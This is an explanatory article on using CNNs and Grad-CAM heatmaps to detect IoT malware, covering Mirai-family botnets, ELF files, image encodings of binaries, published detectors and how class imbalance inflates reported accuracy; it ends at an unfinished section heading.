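# Explainable deep learning for IoT malware detection: what Grad-CAM shows about detectors

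## What is IoT malware, and how can a neural network recognise it?

IoT malware is malicious software that infects Internet-of-Things (IoT) devices, which are networked devices with limited computing power, such as cameras, routers and sensors. They usually run embedded Linux, a small version of Linux. Security researchers train neural networks to detect this malware, often by turning a program file or a record of network traffic into an image and classifying it with a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of network suited to pictures. The CNN gives a verdict but no reason for it. Grad-CAM, a method from computer vision, partly explains the verdict by marking the regions of the image that raised the network's score.

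### Why the devices are easy to infect

Many owners never change the password that came with their router or camera, and anyone can look up the manufacturer's default. The other weakness is missing updates. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, more than 500,000 machines on the internet still ran Boa, a small web server, in July 2026, although its development ended in 2005. Boa often enters a product inside the software kit that a chip maker supplies, so the company that sells the product may not know it is there. Owners cannot remove it themselves because the firmware, the device's built-in software, ships as one signed block that only the vendor can replace, and vendors release no updates for products that are out of support.

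Attackers exploit this for a long time. *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises the attacks that the security company Zscaler blocked for its customers in the year up to August 2026. The oldest flaw attackers tried to exploit was a 13-year-old hole in Linksys routers. More than 93% of the attacks aimed at specific devices targeted routers and cameras.

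### Mirai, Gafgyt and their descendants

Analysts sort malicious programs into families, groups that share code or ancestry. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, is by far the most common IoT family: it made up 92.9% of the unique malware payloads in the Zscaler data. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, described how it spreads, working from the source code that one of its creators had published:

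1. An infected device sends connection requests to pseudorandom internet addresses, on the ports that serve Telnet, an old protocol for remote login.
2. When a device answers, Mirai tries ten username and password pairs, which it draws at random from a built-in list of 62.
3. If a login works, Mirai sends the address and the password to a report server.
4. A separate loader program logs in, determines what system the device runs, and installs a copy of Mirai for that type of processor.
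5. The new copy deletes its own file, hides behind a random process name and shuts down competing malware. It then scans for more victims and carries out commands from a server under the operator's control.

Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Such a network of infected devices is called a botnet, and operators use it mainly for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it fails. Mirai's attack on the website of the journalist Brian Krebs in September 2016 reached 623 gigabits per second. A decade later, the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports that four botnets contained more than three million devices in total and that some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second.

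Gafgyt, also called BASHLITE, is Mirai's predecessor. It guessed from six usernames and 14 passwords and lacked Mirai's fast scanner. It also has active derivatives. ThaiCERT's *New C0XMO Botnet Malware Targets DD-WRT Router Vulnerability* (2026) describes one that enters through a flaw in router firmware, guesses Telnet and SSH passwords on the surrounding network, schedules itself to run every 15 minutes and supports 19 attack methods. Some newer botnets have other uses, such as the one in Poireault's *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (2026), which makes infected devices relay other people's traffic.

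Malware operators copy and adapt one another's code, so the border between two families is partly a matter of convention. The copying also helps detection, because programs built from the same source code have some bytes in common. Antonakakis and colleagues set up decoy devices and collected 151 different program files that attackers tried to install. A simple rule that searched each file for text strings from the published Mirai code matched 141 of them. A neural network can learn such patterns without anyone writing the rule.

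### What an ELF file contains

Linux programs, and therefore most programs for IoT devices, come in the Executable and Linkable Format (ELF). Xinuos' *ELF Object File Format* (2025), the official specification, defines these parts, among others:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| ELF header | Four identifying bytes (the last three spell "ELF"), the file's class (32-bit or 64-bit), the byte order, the processor type in a field named `e_machine`, and the address where execution starts |
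| Program header table | Directions for loading the file: which stretches of it, called segments, go where in memory |
| `.text` | The program's machine instructions |
| `.rodata` | Read-only data, such as fixed text messages |
| `.data` | Variables that have a starting value |
| `.bss` | Variables without a starting value; this section takes up no space in the file |
| Section header table | The name, position and size of each section |

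Only the ELF header has a fixed position, at the start of the file. A program needs its program header table to run, but not its section header table. A malware author can therefore strip out the section names without breaking the program, which makes it harder for an analyst to tell which section a byte belongs to.

Unlike desktop computers, IoT devices use many kinds of processor. *Deep Learning Based XIoT Malware Analysis* (Darwish, Abdelsalam and Khorsandroo, 2024) lists ARM, x86, PowerPC, SPARC and several versions of MIPS, among others. Attackers therefore compile the same source program once for each processor (Qian, Miao and colleagues, 2025, *Feature-Oriented IoT Malware Analysis*). The 32-bit versions of MIPS, ARM and x86 together accounted for 74% of the 1,028 Mirai samples that Antonakakis and colleagues gathered. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025)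 cites a larger collection of more than 166,000 Linux samples that spans six processor architectures. This variety complicates detection from raw bytes, because the same line of source code produces quite different bytes in `.text` on ARM and on MIPS, while the messages in `.rodata` can stay identical.

Windows programs use another format, Portable Executable (PE), and Android apps carry their code in DEX files. A finding about one format may not apply to the others.

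### Static, dynamic and traffic analysis

Static analysis examines a file's instructions, text strings, header fields or bytes without running the file. It takes little computation and works for any processor type, since nothing has to execute. Its weakness is packing, where the malware author compresses or encrypts the program so that the original bytes appear only at run time.

Dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records its behaviour, such as which files it opens, which processes it starts and which servers it contacts. Packing is less of an obstacle here, but the sandbox must match the processor and system the program was built for, and the analyst sees only what the program does during the test.

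Traffic analysis examines the data that devices send and receive rather than the program itself. It suits IoT devices, which often cannot run security software. For example, every connection request carries a sequence number, which is normally random, but Mirai sets it equal to the address it is contacting. The odds of this happening by chance are one in 2³², or about four billion. By searching for this match in traffic to 4.7 million unused addresses, Antonakakis and colleagues counted 116.2 billion Mirai probes. Qian and colleagues class traffic analysis as dynamic analysis because traffic is a record of behaviour. Treating it separately is more useful here because an image made from traffic contains no part of the program file.

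### How a CNN classifies an image

The steps are easiest to follow on a very small image, such as one made from a 25-byte file. Arranging the bytes in five rows of five and drawing each as a grey pixel, from black for 0 to white for 255, gives a kind of image called a byteplot. In the example below, every byte is either 0 or 255, and dividing by 255 makes black 0 and white 1.

```
image         feature map    after pooling
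0 0 0 0 0     0 1 0 0        2 0
0 0 1 1 1     0 2 0 0        1 0
0 0 1 1 1     0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

**Filter and feature map.** A filter is a small grid of numbers. The one in this example is 2 × 2, with −1 in both left cells and 1 in both right cells. The network lays the filter over the top-left corner of the image, multiplies each of the four pixels by the number on top of it, and adds the products. It then moves the filter one pixel at a time and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. The 16 results form the feature map. This filter gives a high value wherever a dark area meets a bright area on its right, and the 2 in the map marks the place where that edge is complete. Most networks also replace negative results with zero, though none occur here.

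The network next shrinks the map by pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which leaves four numbers. Shifting the pattern by a pixel now affects the result less, but some information about position is lost because the 2 could have come from any of the four places in its block.

**Class score.** For each class, the last layer multiplies the pooled values by that class's weights and adds the products to get a raw output called the class score, or logit. Suppose the weights for the top-left and bottom-left values are 1 and 0.5 for "malicious", and 0.5 and −0.5 for "benign". The two right-hand values are zero, so their weights don't affect the scores. The malicious score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the benign score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

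**Softmax.** To turn scores into probabilities, the network applies the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the score of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. With scores of 2.5 for "malicious" and 0.5 for "benign", the probability of "malicious" is about 88%. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If the benign score fell to −1.5, the probability of "malicious" would rise to about 98%, even though the malicious score had not changed. It therefore matters whether an explanation method uses the class score or the probability.

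The **gradient** is the rate at which an output changes when one of the numbers used to compute it changes slightly. If the 2 in the feature map rises to 2.1, the malicious score rises by 0.1, so the gradient at that position is 1. If the 1 just below it rises to 1.1, the score rises by 0.05, so the gradient there is 0.5. Gradients can also be calculated for the pixels. The first white pixel in the third row contributes to both of those values, and its gradient is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

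Real networks have many layers, each with many filters. A filter in a deeper layer slides over the feature maps of the layer before, so each of its output values depends on a wider patch of the original image. The network learns its filters from many labelled examples. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to every weight and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Explanation methods such as Grad-CAM also compute gradients, but they leave the weights unchanged and take the gradient of a class score with respect to the feature maps.

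### Why analysts want an explanation

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's decision that a separate method produces afterwards, without altering the model. For image-based detectors, it is usually a heatmap, a grid over the input image that shows how important each region is to a class score.

A heatmap can show an analyst where to start reading a file of several hundred thousand bytes that has raised an alarm. It can also help to check whether the detector is right for the wrong reasons. *Classifying IoT firmware security threats using image analysis and deep learning* (Rouagubi, El Youssofi and Chougdali, 2025) reports 100% accuracy for two of its CNNs, which were trained on images of the first 1,024 bytes of ELF files. Those bytes include the header, which gives the processor type in a field called `e_machine`. If most malicious files in a collection were for MIPS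 and most harmless ones for x86, a network could do very well using that field alone, but it would then raise a false alarm on nearly every harmless MIPS program. The accuracy figure would not reveal this, but a heatmap might, provided that it marks what the network actually uses, a property researchers call faithfulness.

### How researchers measure a detector

Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. It flags 90 of the malicious files and mistakenly flags 18 of the 900 benign ones.

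- Accuracy is the share of all files that the detector labels correctly: (90 + 882) / 1,000, or 97.2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious: 90 / 108, or 83.3%.
- Recall is the share of malicious files that the detector flags: 90 / 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags: 18 / 900, or 2%.

Many papers also give the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in a single number (their harmonic mean, here 86.5%).

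Accuracy and precision depend heavily on the mix of files. If the same detector scans 100,000 files of which only 100 are malicious, a mix closer to everyday use, it still flags 90 of the malicious files but also flags 1,998 benign ones. Precision drops to about 4%, while accuracy rises slightly to 98%. When malware is rare, even a low false-positive rate can leave an analyst with mostly false alarms.

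Accuracy can also be misleading in family classification, the task of assigning a malicious program to a known group. With the family proportions that Zscaler observed, a classifier that labelled every file "Mirai" would be 92.9% accurate but would never identify any other family. A careful evaluation therefore reports precision and recall for each family.

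## How are deep-learning malware detectors for IoT devices built?

Researchers build a detector by collecting labelled examples, converting each one into an image or a row of numbers, training a network on them, and installing the result on a device, a network gateway or a server. The choices at each stage limit what the network can learn. They also limit what a heatmap can show, because it only marks regions of the image that the network received.

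### Collecting samples

Researchers collect a lot of IoT malware with honeypots, decoy devices that invite attacks and save whatever the attackers install. One honeypot, IoTPOT, imitates devices with eight types of processor and waits for Telnet logins. To label the files, researchers often submit them to VirusTotal, which scans each file with many antivirus programs, and use the majority result.

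Harmless programs have to come from elsewhere. *Lightweight Classification of IoT Malware based on Image Recognition* (Su, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2018) takes them from the system files of Ubuntu, a version of Linux for ordinary computers. *On the Use of Machine Learning for Modern IoT ELF Malware Detection* (Souza and Batista, 2025) uses 1,863 benign and 3,306 malicious Linux programs. The *CIC-YNU-IoTMal Dataset 2026* (Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, 2026) combines 10,000 malware samples from IoTPOT with benign programs generated by large language models. The two classes can therefore differ in processor type, compiler or origin as well as in purpose, and a network can learn to use any of these differences to separate them.

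### Turning a file into an image

The most common encoding is the byteplot, which Nataraj and colleagues introduced for malware in 2011. It keeps every byte's value and order, so long runs of zeros, text messages and machine code each have their own texture. However, Brosolo, Conti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Security Through the Eyes of AI* that each line break separates bytes that were neighbours in the file. The layout also places bytes with no special connection next to each other. In an image 256 pixels wide, the pixel directly below a byte is the byte 256 positions later, yet a CNN filter treats vertical neighbours just like horizontal ones.

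A space-filling curve reduces this problem by changing the order in which the bytes fill the image. The grids below show where the first 16 bytes of a file, numbered from 0, go in a row-by-row layout and along a Hilbert curve.

```
row by row         Hilbert curve
 0  1  2  3         0  1 14 15
 4  5  6  7         3  2 13 12
 8  9 10 11         4  7  8 11
12 13 14 15         5  6  9 10
```

In the left grid, bytes 3 and 4 are at opposite edges. Along the Hilbert curve, consecutive bytes always touch, and a stretch such as bytes 4 to 7 forms a compact square. Some bytes that are far apart in the sequence still touch, such as bytes 1 and 14.

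An entropy map shows how varied the bytes in each part of a file are, rather than the bytes themselves. The usual procedure divides the file into blocks and calculates for each block

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of bytes in the block that have the value $i$. A block of identical bytes has an entropy of 0. If half the bytes are 0 and half are 255, the entropy is 1, and a block in which all 256 values are equally common reaches the maximum of 8. Drawing these values along a Hilbert curve gives a map of the file in which compressed or encrypted parts stand out as bright patches, which makes it useful for spotting packing. The map loses the content, however. Two blocks with completely different instructions can have the same entropy.

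A byte-pair table, also called a bigram or Markov image, records how often one byte value follows another. It always has 256 rows and 256 columns. The cell in row $m$ and column $n$ holds the estimated probability that a byte with value $m$ has a byte with value $n$ after it:

$$P(n \mid m) = \frac{f(m,n)}{\sum_{k=0}^{255} f(m,k)}$$

Here $f(m,n)$ is the number of times the pair occurs. For example, the six bytes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 contain the pair (0, 0) twice, (0, 1) twice and (1, 0) once, so $P(0 \mid 0)$ and $P(1 \mid 0)$ are both 0.5, while $P(0 \mid 1)$ is 1. One weakness is that a pair that occurs only once, like (1, 0) here, can produce the brightest cell in its row. The table also keeps local patterns but discards their position, so swapping the two halves of a file would change only one pair and leave the table almost identical.

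RGB images have three channels, red, green and blue, which researchers fill in different ways. Some put three consecutive bytes into each pixel, which cuts the number of pixels to a third without losing any data. Others give each channel a different encoding. One design that Brosolo and colleagues describe combines a grey-level matrix, a Markov image and an entropy graph. A simpler method applies a colour scale to a byteplot. In one study this improved accuracy, although the colours add no information to the grey values. Researchers may use RGB images partly because networks trained on photographs expect three channels.

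### Bringing images to one size

Program files vary greatly in length, but most CNNs need images of one size because their last layers have a fixed number of weights. Developers therefore usually shrink or stretch the byteplot. A 64 × 64 image has 4,096 pixels, so each pixel represents about 25 bytes of a 100-kilobyte file. Averaging those bytes loses fine detail, such as a single password or network address.

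Truncation leaves the bytes it keeps unchanged but discards the rest. If a network receives only the first 1,024 bytes of each file, changes a malware author makes later in the file cannot affect the verdict. A third option, included in the survey by Darwish and colleagues, is spatial pyramid pooling. This layer accepts feature maps of any size, divides each one into fixed numbers of regions, for example 16, 4 and 1, and keeps one value from each region. In this example, every map yields 21 values whatever the length of the file. The earlier layers process the image at its original resolution, but long files take more time and memory.

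A byte-pair table avoids the problem altogether because its size never changes.

### Training and transfer learning

Large networks need more labelled malware than most researchers have. A common solution is transfer learning, in which a network first trains on a much larger dataset, usually ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The early layers of such a network respond to edges and textures, which also occur in byteplots.

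Researchers then adapt the network to malware, often in two stages:

1. They replace the last layer, which distinguishes categories of photograph, with a new one for "malicious" and "benign" or for malware families. They freeze all the older weights and train only the new layer.
2. They unfreeze some of the later layers and continue training with a much lower learning rate, so that the weights change only slightly. The earliest layers often stay frozen.

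Training the whole network from the start would be risky because the new layer begins with random weights, and its large errors could damage the filters the network has already learned. Freezing part of the network also means that fewer weights can adapt to a small dataset. The Android detector in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence-Based IoT Device Malware Detection Mechanism Using Image Visualization* was fine-tuned this way, with some blocks frozen and the others retrained.

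Many teams also enlarge their training set by rotating, mirroring or stretching its images. This practice comes from work with photographs, where mirroring an image doesn't change what it shows. Mirroring a byteplot reverses the bytes in each row, and the resulting file would not run. The extra images may reduce overfitting, the tendency to memorise training examples, but they also encourage the network to ignore position and direction, which matter in a program file.

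### A two-layer network from 2018

Su and colleagues wanted a detector small enough to run on the IoT device. They started with 500 malware samples from IoTPOT, grouped them into the Mirai and Gafgyt families, and removed files until the two families and the benign class were the same size. This left 365 files, which they converted to byteplots of 64 × 64 pixels.

Their CNN has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 72 filters of 3 × 3 cells. Max pooling after each layer halves the width and height. Every remaining value then goes to each of the 256 units in a fully connected layer, which feeds the softmax output. The layer sizes imply between 3.6 and 4.7 million weights, depending on how the network treats the image borders, and nearly all are in the fully connected layer.

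The team tested the network five times, each time on 45 new files. It separated malicious from benign programs with 94.0% accuracy. With three classes (benign, Mirai and Gafgyt), accuracy fell to 81.8%, mainly because the network labelled 16 of the 75 Gafgyt test files as Mirai and 16 of the 75 Mirai files as Gafgyt. This confusion is not surprising, since IoT botnets share a lot of code. The network also labelled five Gafgyt files, but no Mirai files, as benign. With so few files per class, each error changes a class's result by 1.3 percentage points, so the experiment shows that the approach can work but gives little evidence of how accurate it would be in use.

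Su and colleagues reported classification times between 0.0003 and 0.0241 seconds per image, depending on the class. A CNN does practically the same arithmetic for every image of a given size, so the difference probably comes from something else, such as start-up time.

### A channel-boosted network from 2022

Later designs are more elaborate. The detector in *IoT malware detection architecture using a novel channel boosted and squeezed CNN* (Asam, Khan and colleagues, 2022) has three blocks that split, transform and merge the data. Each block sends its input along four parallel branches with different combinations of convolution and pooling. Average pooling smooths a region, while max pooling emphasises its edges. Some filters are dilated, with gaps between their cells. A dilated 3 × 3 filter can cover a 5 × 5 area with only nine weights, so the network picks up larger patterns with little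 extra computation. At the end of the block, the network stacks the feature maps from all four branches, which the team calls channel boosting. Channel squeezing then reduces the number of maps to limit computation.

The team trained and tested the network on 14,733 malicious and 2,486 benign greyscale images, which they describe as made from unpacked ELF files. The images may come from Android software, though, because Brosolo and colleagues list an Android collection with exactly the same two counts.

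The network reached 97.93% accuracy, with a precision of 0.986 and a recall of 0.887. For comparison, the team fine-tuned nine well-known CNNs pretrained on ImageNet. AlexNet, from 2012, reached 92.86% accuracy, and the newer Xception reached 96.57%. The new network's F1 score was only slightly higher than Xception's, at 0.939 against 0.934.

The published numbers fit much better if the recall refers to the benign files rather than the malware. Malware makes up about 86% of the images, so a detector that missed 11.3% of it could not be more than about 90% accurate. If the recall does refer to the benign files, the network classified about one harmless file in nine as malware, which would be a serious problem in everyday use, where nearly all files are harmless.

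Speed is another limitation. Classifying one image took about two seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics processor, which is far more powerful than a camera or router.

### A hybrid network for the Raspberry Pi

Sait and Alkhurayyif (2026), in *Hybrid Malware Detection Model for Internet of Things Environment*, combined several existing designs and tested the result on a Raspberry Pi 4, a credit-card-sized computer. They joined the bytes of each file to a coded record of its system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, and counted how often each byte value occurred. They turned this histogram into a greyscale image, converted it to RGB using a fixed factor for each colour, sharpened the contrast and resized it to 224 × 224 pixels. Unlike a byteplot, a histogram doesn't record where each byte was in the file, so an analyst can't use a heatmap of the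 image to locate code.

The image then passes through two networks in parallel. One is MobileNetV2, a CNN designed for phones, which looks for local patterns. It saves computation with depthwise separable convolutions, which the survey *Intelligent defense at the edge* describes as one of the main techniques for making CNNs lighter. An ordinary layer that turns 32 feature maps into 64 with 3 × 3 filters needs 3 × 3 × 32 × 64 = 18,432 weights. The separable version first applies one 3 × 3 filter to each input map, which takes 288 weights, and then mixes the results with 1 × 1 filters, which takes 2,048, for a total of about an eighth as many. The team chose MobileNetV2's training settings with grey wolf optimisation, which repeatedly moves a group of candidate solutions towards the best ones found so far.

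The parallel network is ResNeXt, a CNN that divides its filters into groups, followed by Linformer attention. Attention compares every patch of an image with every other patch, which helps the network relate distant regions. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of patches, so 1,000 patches need a million comparisons. Linformer first compresses the patches into a shorter list of fixed length, say 100, and compares each patch with that list, which takes 100,000 comparisons. A learned gate then weights the features from each network, and a fully connected layer produces the classification.

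On the same 17,219 samples that Asam and colleagues used, the hybrid reached 98.94% accuracy, or about 27 errors in 2,583 test images. On images made from IoT-23, a collection of network traffic, it reached 98.23%. Asam and colleagues describe the 17,219 samples as ready-made images, which cannot be executed, so it is unclear where the system-call records came from. The two papers also differ on whether the files include packed ones. To show that the hybrid beats other networks, Sait and Alkhurayyif cite p-values "less than 0.5", but the usual threshold is 0.05, so this may be a misprint.

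Quantisation made the network small enough for the Raspberry Pi by storing its weights as 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals. This shrank the model by about 60% and reduced accuracy by less than 0.3%. The finished model has 4.2 million parameters and takes 1.42 seconds per file.

### Detectors that read traffic

Other detectors classify network flows instead of program files. A flow summarizes a single connection, with details such as the ports, the duration and the number of bytes sent. Much of this work relies on the IoT-23 dataset. The Stratosphere Laboratory's *Aposemat IoT-23* describes running malware on a Raspberry Pi and recording harmless traffic from a smart lamp, an Amazon Echo and a door lock. The types of traffic in IoT-23 are very unevenly represented. *The Proposition and Evaluation of the RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 Network Intrusion Detection Dataset* lists 213.9 million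 records for one type of port scan but only two for Mirai's command traffic.

Liu, Cao and Cao (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection*, took about 5,000 records from each of five classes: benign traffic, command-and-control traffic, DDoS attacks, port scans and the malware Okiru. They described each flow with 80 numbers and grouped the flows into overlapping windows of ten. Three convolutional layers slide filters along these numbers in one dimension, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the resulting sequence. An LSTM reads its input step by step and carries a memory $C_t$ from each step to the next:

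$$C_t = f_t \, C_{t-1} + i_t \, \tilde{C}_t$$

At every step, the network computes two factors between 0 and 1, $f_t$ for how much of the old memory to keep and $i_t$ for how much of the new information $\tilde{C}_t$ to add. This should help with behaviour that unfolds over several connections, such as a scan followed by an attack.

The combined network reached 99.92% accuracy, but each part's contribution is unclear. The paper gives the accuracy of the LSTM alone as 98.7% in one table and 60.0% in another. If the researchers drew 5,000 records from millions, the ten neighbouring rows in each window were not necessarily successive connections, and the LSTM would have had little real order to learn from.

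CNNs can also take traffic in other forms. *Malware detection in IoT networks with CNNs and integrated feature engineering* (Abd-Ellah, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026) uses language-processing methods to convert text-like fields, such as protocol names, into fixed-length lists of numbers. Some researchers draw the raw bytes of a traffic recording as a byteplot.

### Device, gateway or cloud

A detector on the device can check a program before it runs, works without an internet connection and keeps private data on the device. However, the device has little memory, and the owner usually can't install anything on it because the vendor controls the firmware. A gateway, which connects a local network to the internet, can analyze traffic from every device behind it, but it can inspect a program file only if the file crosses the network unencrypted. Cloud servers can run the largest neural networks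 and quickly gather information about new malware, but they require uploads, which add delays and reduce privacy.

Su and colleagues proposed a system in which a small network on the device flags suspicious programs, and the device sends them, or a summary of them, to a server for closer study. The server also retrains the small network and distributes updates. The researchers tested only the local classifier, so the resources needed to run the whole system remain unknown.

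Recent measurements come mostly from single-board computers:

| Model | Input | Hardware | Model size | Memory in use | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ExLightNet*, 8-bit | Traffic flow | One ARM Cortex-A72 core | 37.1 KB | 41.7 MB | 1.82 ms |
| Hybrid by Sait and Alkhurayyif | Image of a program file | Raspberry Pi 4 | 9.8 MB | Not given separately | 1.42 s |
| Small language model | Traffic | Raspberry Pi 3 | 60 MB | 400 MB | About 2 s |
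| Large language model | Traffic | Raspberry Pi 3 | 4.6 GB | 5.5 GB | About 400 s |
| MobileNetV3-Small | Plant photo | One core of a Raspberry Pi 5 | Not given | 99 MB | 20 ms |
| ResNet50 | Plant photo | One core of a Raspberry Pi 5 | Not given | 202 MB | 420 ms |

The language-model figures come from *Malware Detection at the Edge with Lightweight LLMs* (2025), and those for plant photos from *A comprehensive evaluation of lightweight deep learning models for tomato disease classification*. The plant figures are relevant here because a CNN's running time depends on its design and the image size, not on what the images show, and the photos are 224 × 224 pixels, the same size as the hybrid detector's images.

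The smallest model in the table needs 41.7 MB of memory although it occupies only 37.1 KB on disk. Most of the difference comes from Python and its numerical library, which must be loaded before the model can run. This suggests that the 9.8 MB that Sait and Alkhurayyif call a memory footprint is the size of their model rather than the memory it uses while running. Their running time is also surprisingly long. ResNet50 needs several times as much arithmetic as their model, yet a Raspberry Pi 5 classified an image with it in less than a third of the time their model took on the slower Pi 4. Creating the image, which they say takes substantial computing resources, may account for part of the difference.

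Traffic models need much less computation because a flow is a short list of numbers. ExLightNet, a one-dimensional CNN with 38,328 parameters, makes 549 decisions per second on a single core. Quantisation shortened its time per flow from 2.94 to 1.82 milliseconds. *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT* (2026) reports that quantising a traffic model for the Raspberry Pi 4 reduced its accuracy only from 99.98% to 99.95%.

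Even the older boards in the table are more powerful than many cameras and sensors. The Raspberry Pi 4 in the hybrid's test has four gigabytes of memory, so these results are better evidence of what a gateway could run than of what a smart bulb could.

### What a heatmap adds to the cost

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of one convolutional layer and the gradient of the class score with respect to them. The network already computes the maps during classification, so the program only has to keep them. For MobileNetV2 and a 224 × 224 image, the last convolutional layer produces 1,280 maps of 7 × 7 values, or about 250 KB at 32 bits each. Computing the gradient should take far less time than the classification itself, because only a few small layers lie between the score and that layer. The remaining steps are averaging the gradients, summing the weighted maps and enlarging the result to the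 size of the image.

Software is often the practical obstacle to running Grad-CAM on small devices, because models compressed for them usually contain only the forward calculation. A developer would have to add the gradient step or run it elsewhere. Sait and Alkhurayyif built Grad-CAM into their detector, but their timings do not separate the heatmap from the classification, so Grad-CAM's running time on a Raspberry Pi can only be estimated.

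Some other explanation methods run the network again on hundreds of altered copies of the image. At 1.42 seconds per run, 500 copies would take about 12 minutes. With any method, only an analyst reads the heatmap, and usually only after an alarm, so the device can send the flagged image to a server, where a full-size copy of the model generates the explanation. If that copy is not quantised in the same way, its heatmap may differ slightly from that of the model that raised the alarm.

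## What do the reported accuracy figures measure?

Papers on image-based malware detection often report accuracies of 98 or 99%. These figures predict a detector's performance on a camera or router only if the test files resemble those the device will receive, and often they do not.

### Which programs the datasets contain

Some "IoT" datasets contain no programs for embedded Linux. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence-Based IoT Device Malware Detection Mechanism Using Image Visualization* uses two such datasets, R2-D2 and MalNet, which consist of Android apps. The apps' DEX files hold bytecode that Android's own software translates, so a network trained on images of these files has never processed an ELF header or any MIPS or ARM code.

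Malimg and Big2015, the two standard benchmarks for malware images, contain Windows programs. Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025), in *Through the Static*, added a third Windows collection, VX-Zoo, because the older two are ageing. All three consist entirely of malware, so accuracy on them measures how often a network identifies the correct malware family. A network trained on Malimg would assign any harmless file to one of the dataset's 25 families.

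Linux files are scarcer. *Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues) describes a firmware dataset shared on Kaggle as the first 1,024 bytes of 38,887 ELF files. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) has a similar number of ELF files, which may come from servers as well as small devices. For traffic, *Benchmarking Machine Learning Models for IoT Malware Detection* (2026) reports that IoT-23 contains 325 million flows.

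| Dataset | Platform | Size | Date | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | Windows | 9,339 images | Published 2011 | 25 families; two versions of the Allaple worm make up 49% |
| Big2015 | Windows | 10,860 files | 2015 | Nine families |
| VX-Zoo | Windows | 15,659 files | 2015–2022 | 15 families; the largest makes up 37% |
| R2-D2 | Android | Images from over two million apps | January–August 2017 | Benign and malicious |
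| MalNet | Android | 1,262,025 images | Published 2022 | 696 families |
| Kaggle firmware set | Embedded Linux | 38,887 files | Not given | 97.9% benign |
| Kaggle IoT malware images | Described as Linux, possibly Android | 17,219 images | In use by 2022 | 85.6% malicious |
| EMBER2024, ELF part | Linux | 32,386 files | September 2023–December 2024 | Half and half, plus 386 malicious files that antivirus products first missed |
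| IoT-23 | Network traffic | 325 million flows | 2018–2019 | 20 recordings with malware, three without |

### What a constant answer would score

The firmware set contains 38,073 benign files, 711 malicious ones and 103 samples of "hackware", security tools that are not necessarily malicious but that antivirus programs may flag. A program that labeled every file benign would be 97.91% accurate.

One network trained on these files reached 99.38% accuracy on the quarter held back for testing, which is about 60 errors in 9,722 files. Labelling every file benign would produce about 204 errors, one for each malware or hackware file, so the network did learn something. But accuracy does not show which files it got wrong. If all 60 errors were malware or hackware labelled benign, the network missed almost 30% of those files, whereas it missed none if the errors were all false alarms. A network that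 mislabelled all of the roughly 26 hackware files in the test and made no other errors would score 99.7%.

The Kaggle IoT malware images are imbalanced in the opposite direction, with 2,486 benign and 14,733 malicious samples. A detector that always answered "malware" would be 85.6% accurate. Asam and colleagues reported a higher accuracy for AlexNet, 92.86%, but a recall of only 0.517. As with their own network, the figures are consistent if that recall refers to the benign files. AlexNet would then have mistaken 48% of the benign files for malware. Since those files are 14.4% of the collection, these mistakes alone would lower accuracy to 93.0%, close to the published value.

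In family classification, the large families dominate accuracy in the same way. Researchers can correct for this with the macro-averaged F1 score, which is the plain average of the F1 scores for each family. Joyce and colleagues' classifier for 2,358 families labelled 68.0% of the files correctly but had a macro-averaged F1 of only 0.44. It recognised the common families far better than the many small ones.

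### How many alarms are right

How far precision falls when malware is rare follows from a formula. If a share $\pi$ of all files is malicious, and the detector has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

With 10 malicious files in 10,000, a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, only about one alarm in eleven is right.

The next table keeps the same detector and changes only the mix.

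| Malicious to harmless files | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 to 55 | 64% |
| 1 to 100 | 50% |
| 1 to 999 | 9% |

Many test sets use the ratio in the first row. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) proposes also testing at about 1 to 55, which earlier researchers considered close to the rate of malware on company computers. The third row is an example from *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), which checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper contained at least three. Overlooking the base rate, the share of malware among all files, was one of the rarer mistakes.

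If there is one malicious file for every 999 benign ones, the detector needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for half its alarms to be correct. Most IoT test sets are too small to confirm a rate that low. Asam and colleagues tested on a fifth of their images, including about 497 benign ones. Even with no false positives on those, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.6%.

### Copies of training files in the test set

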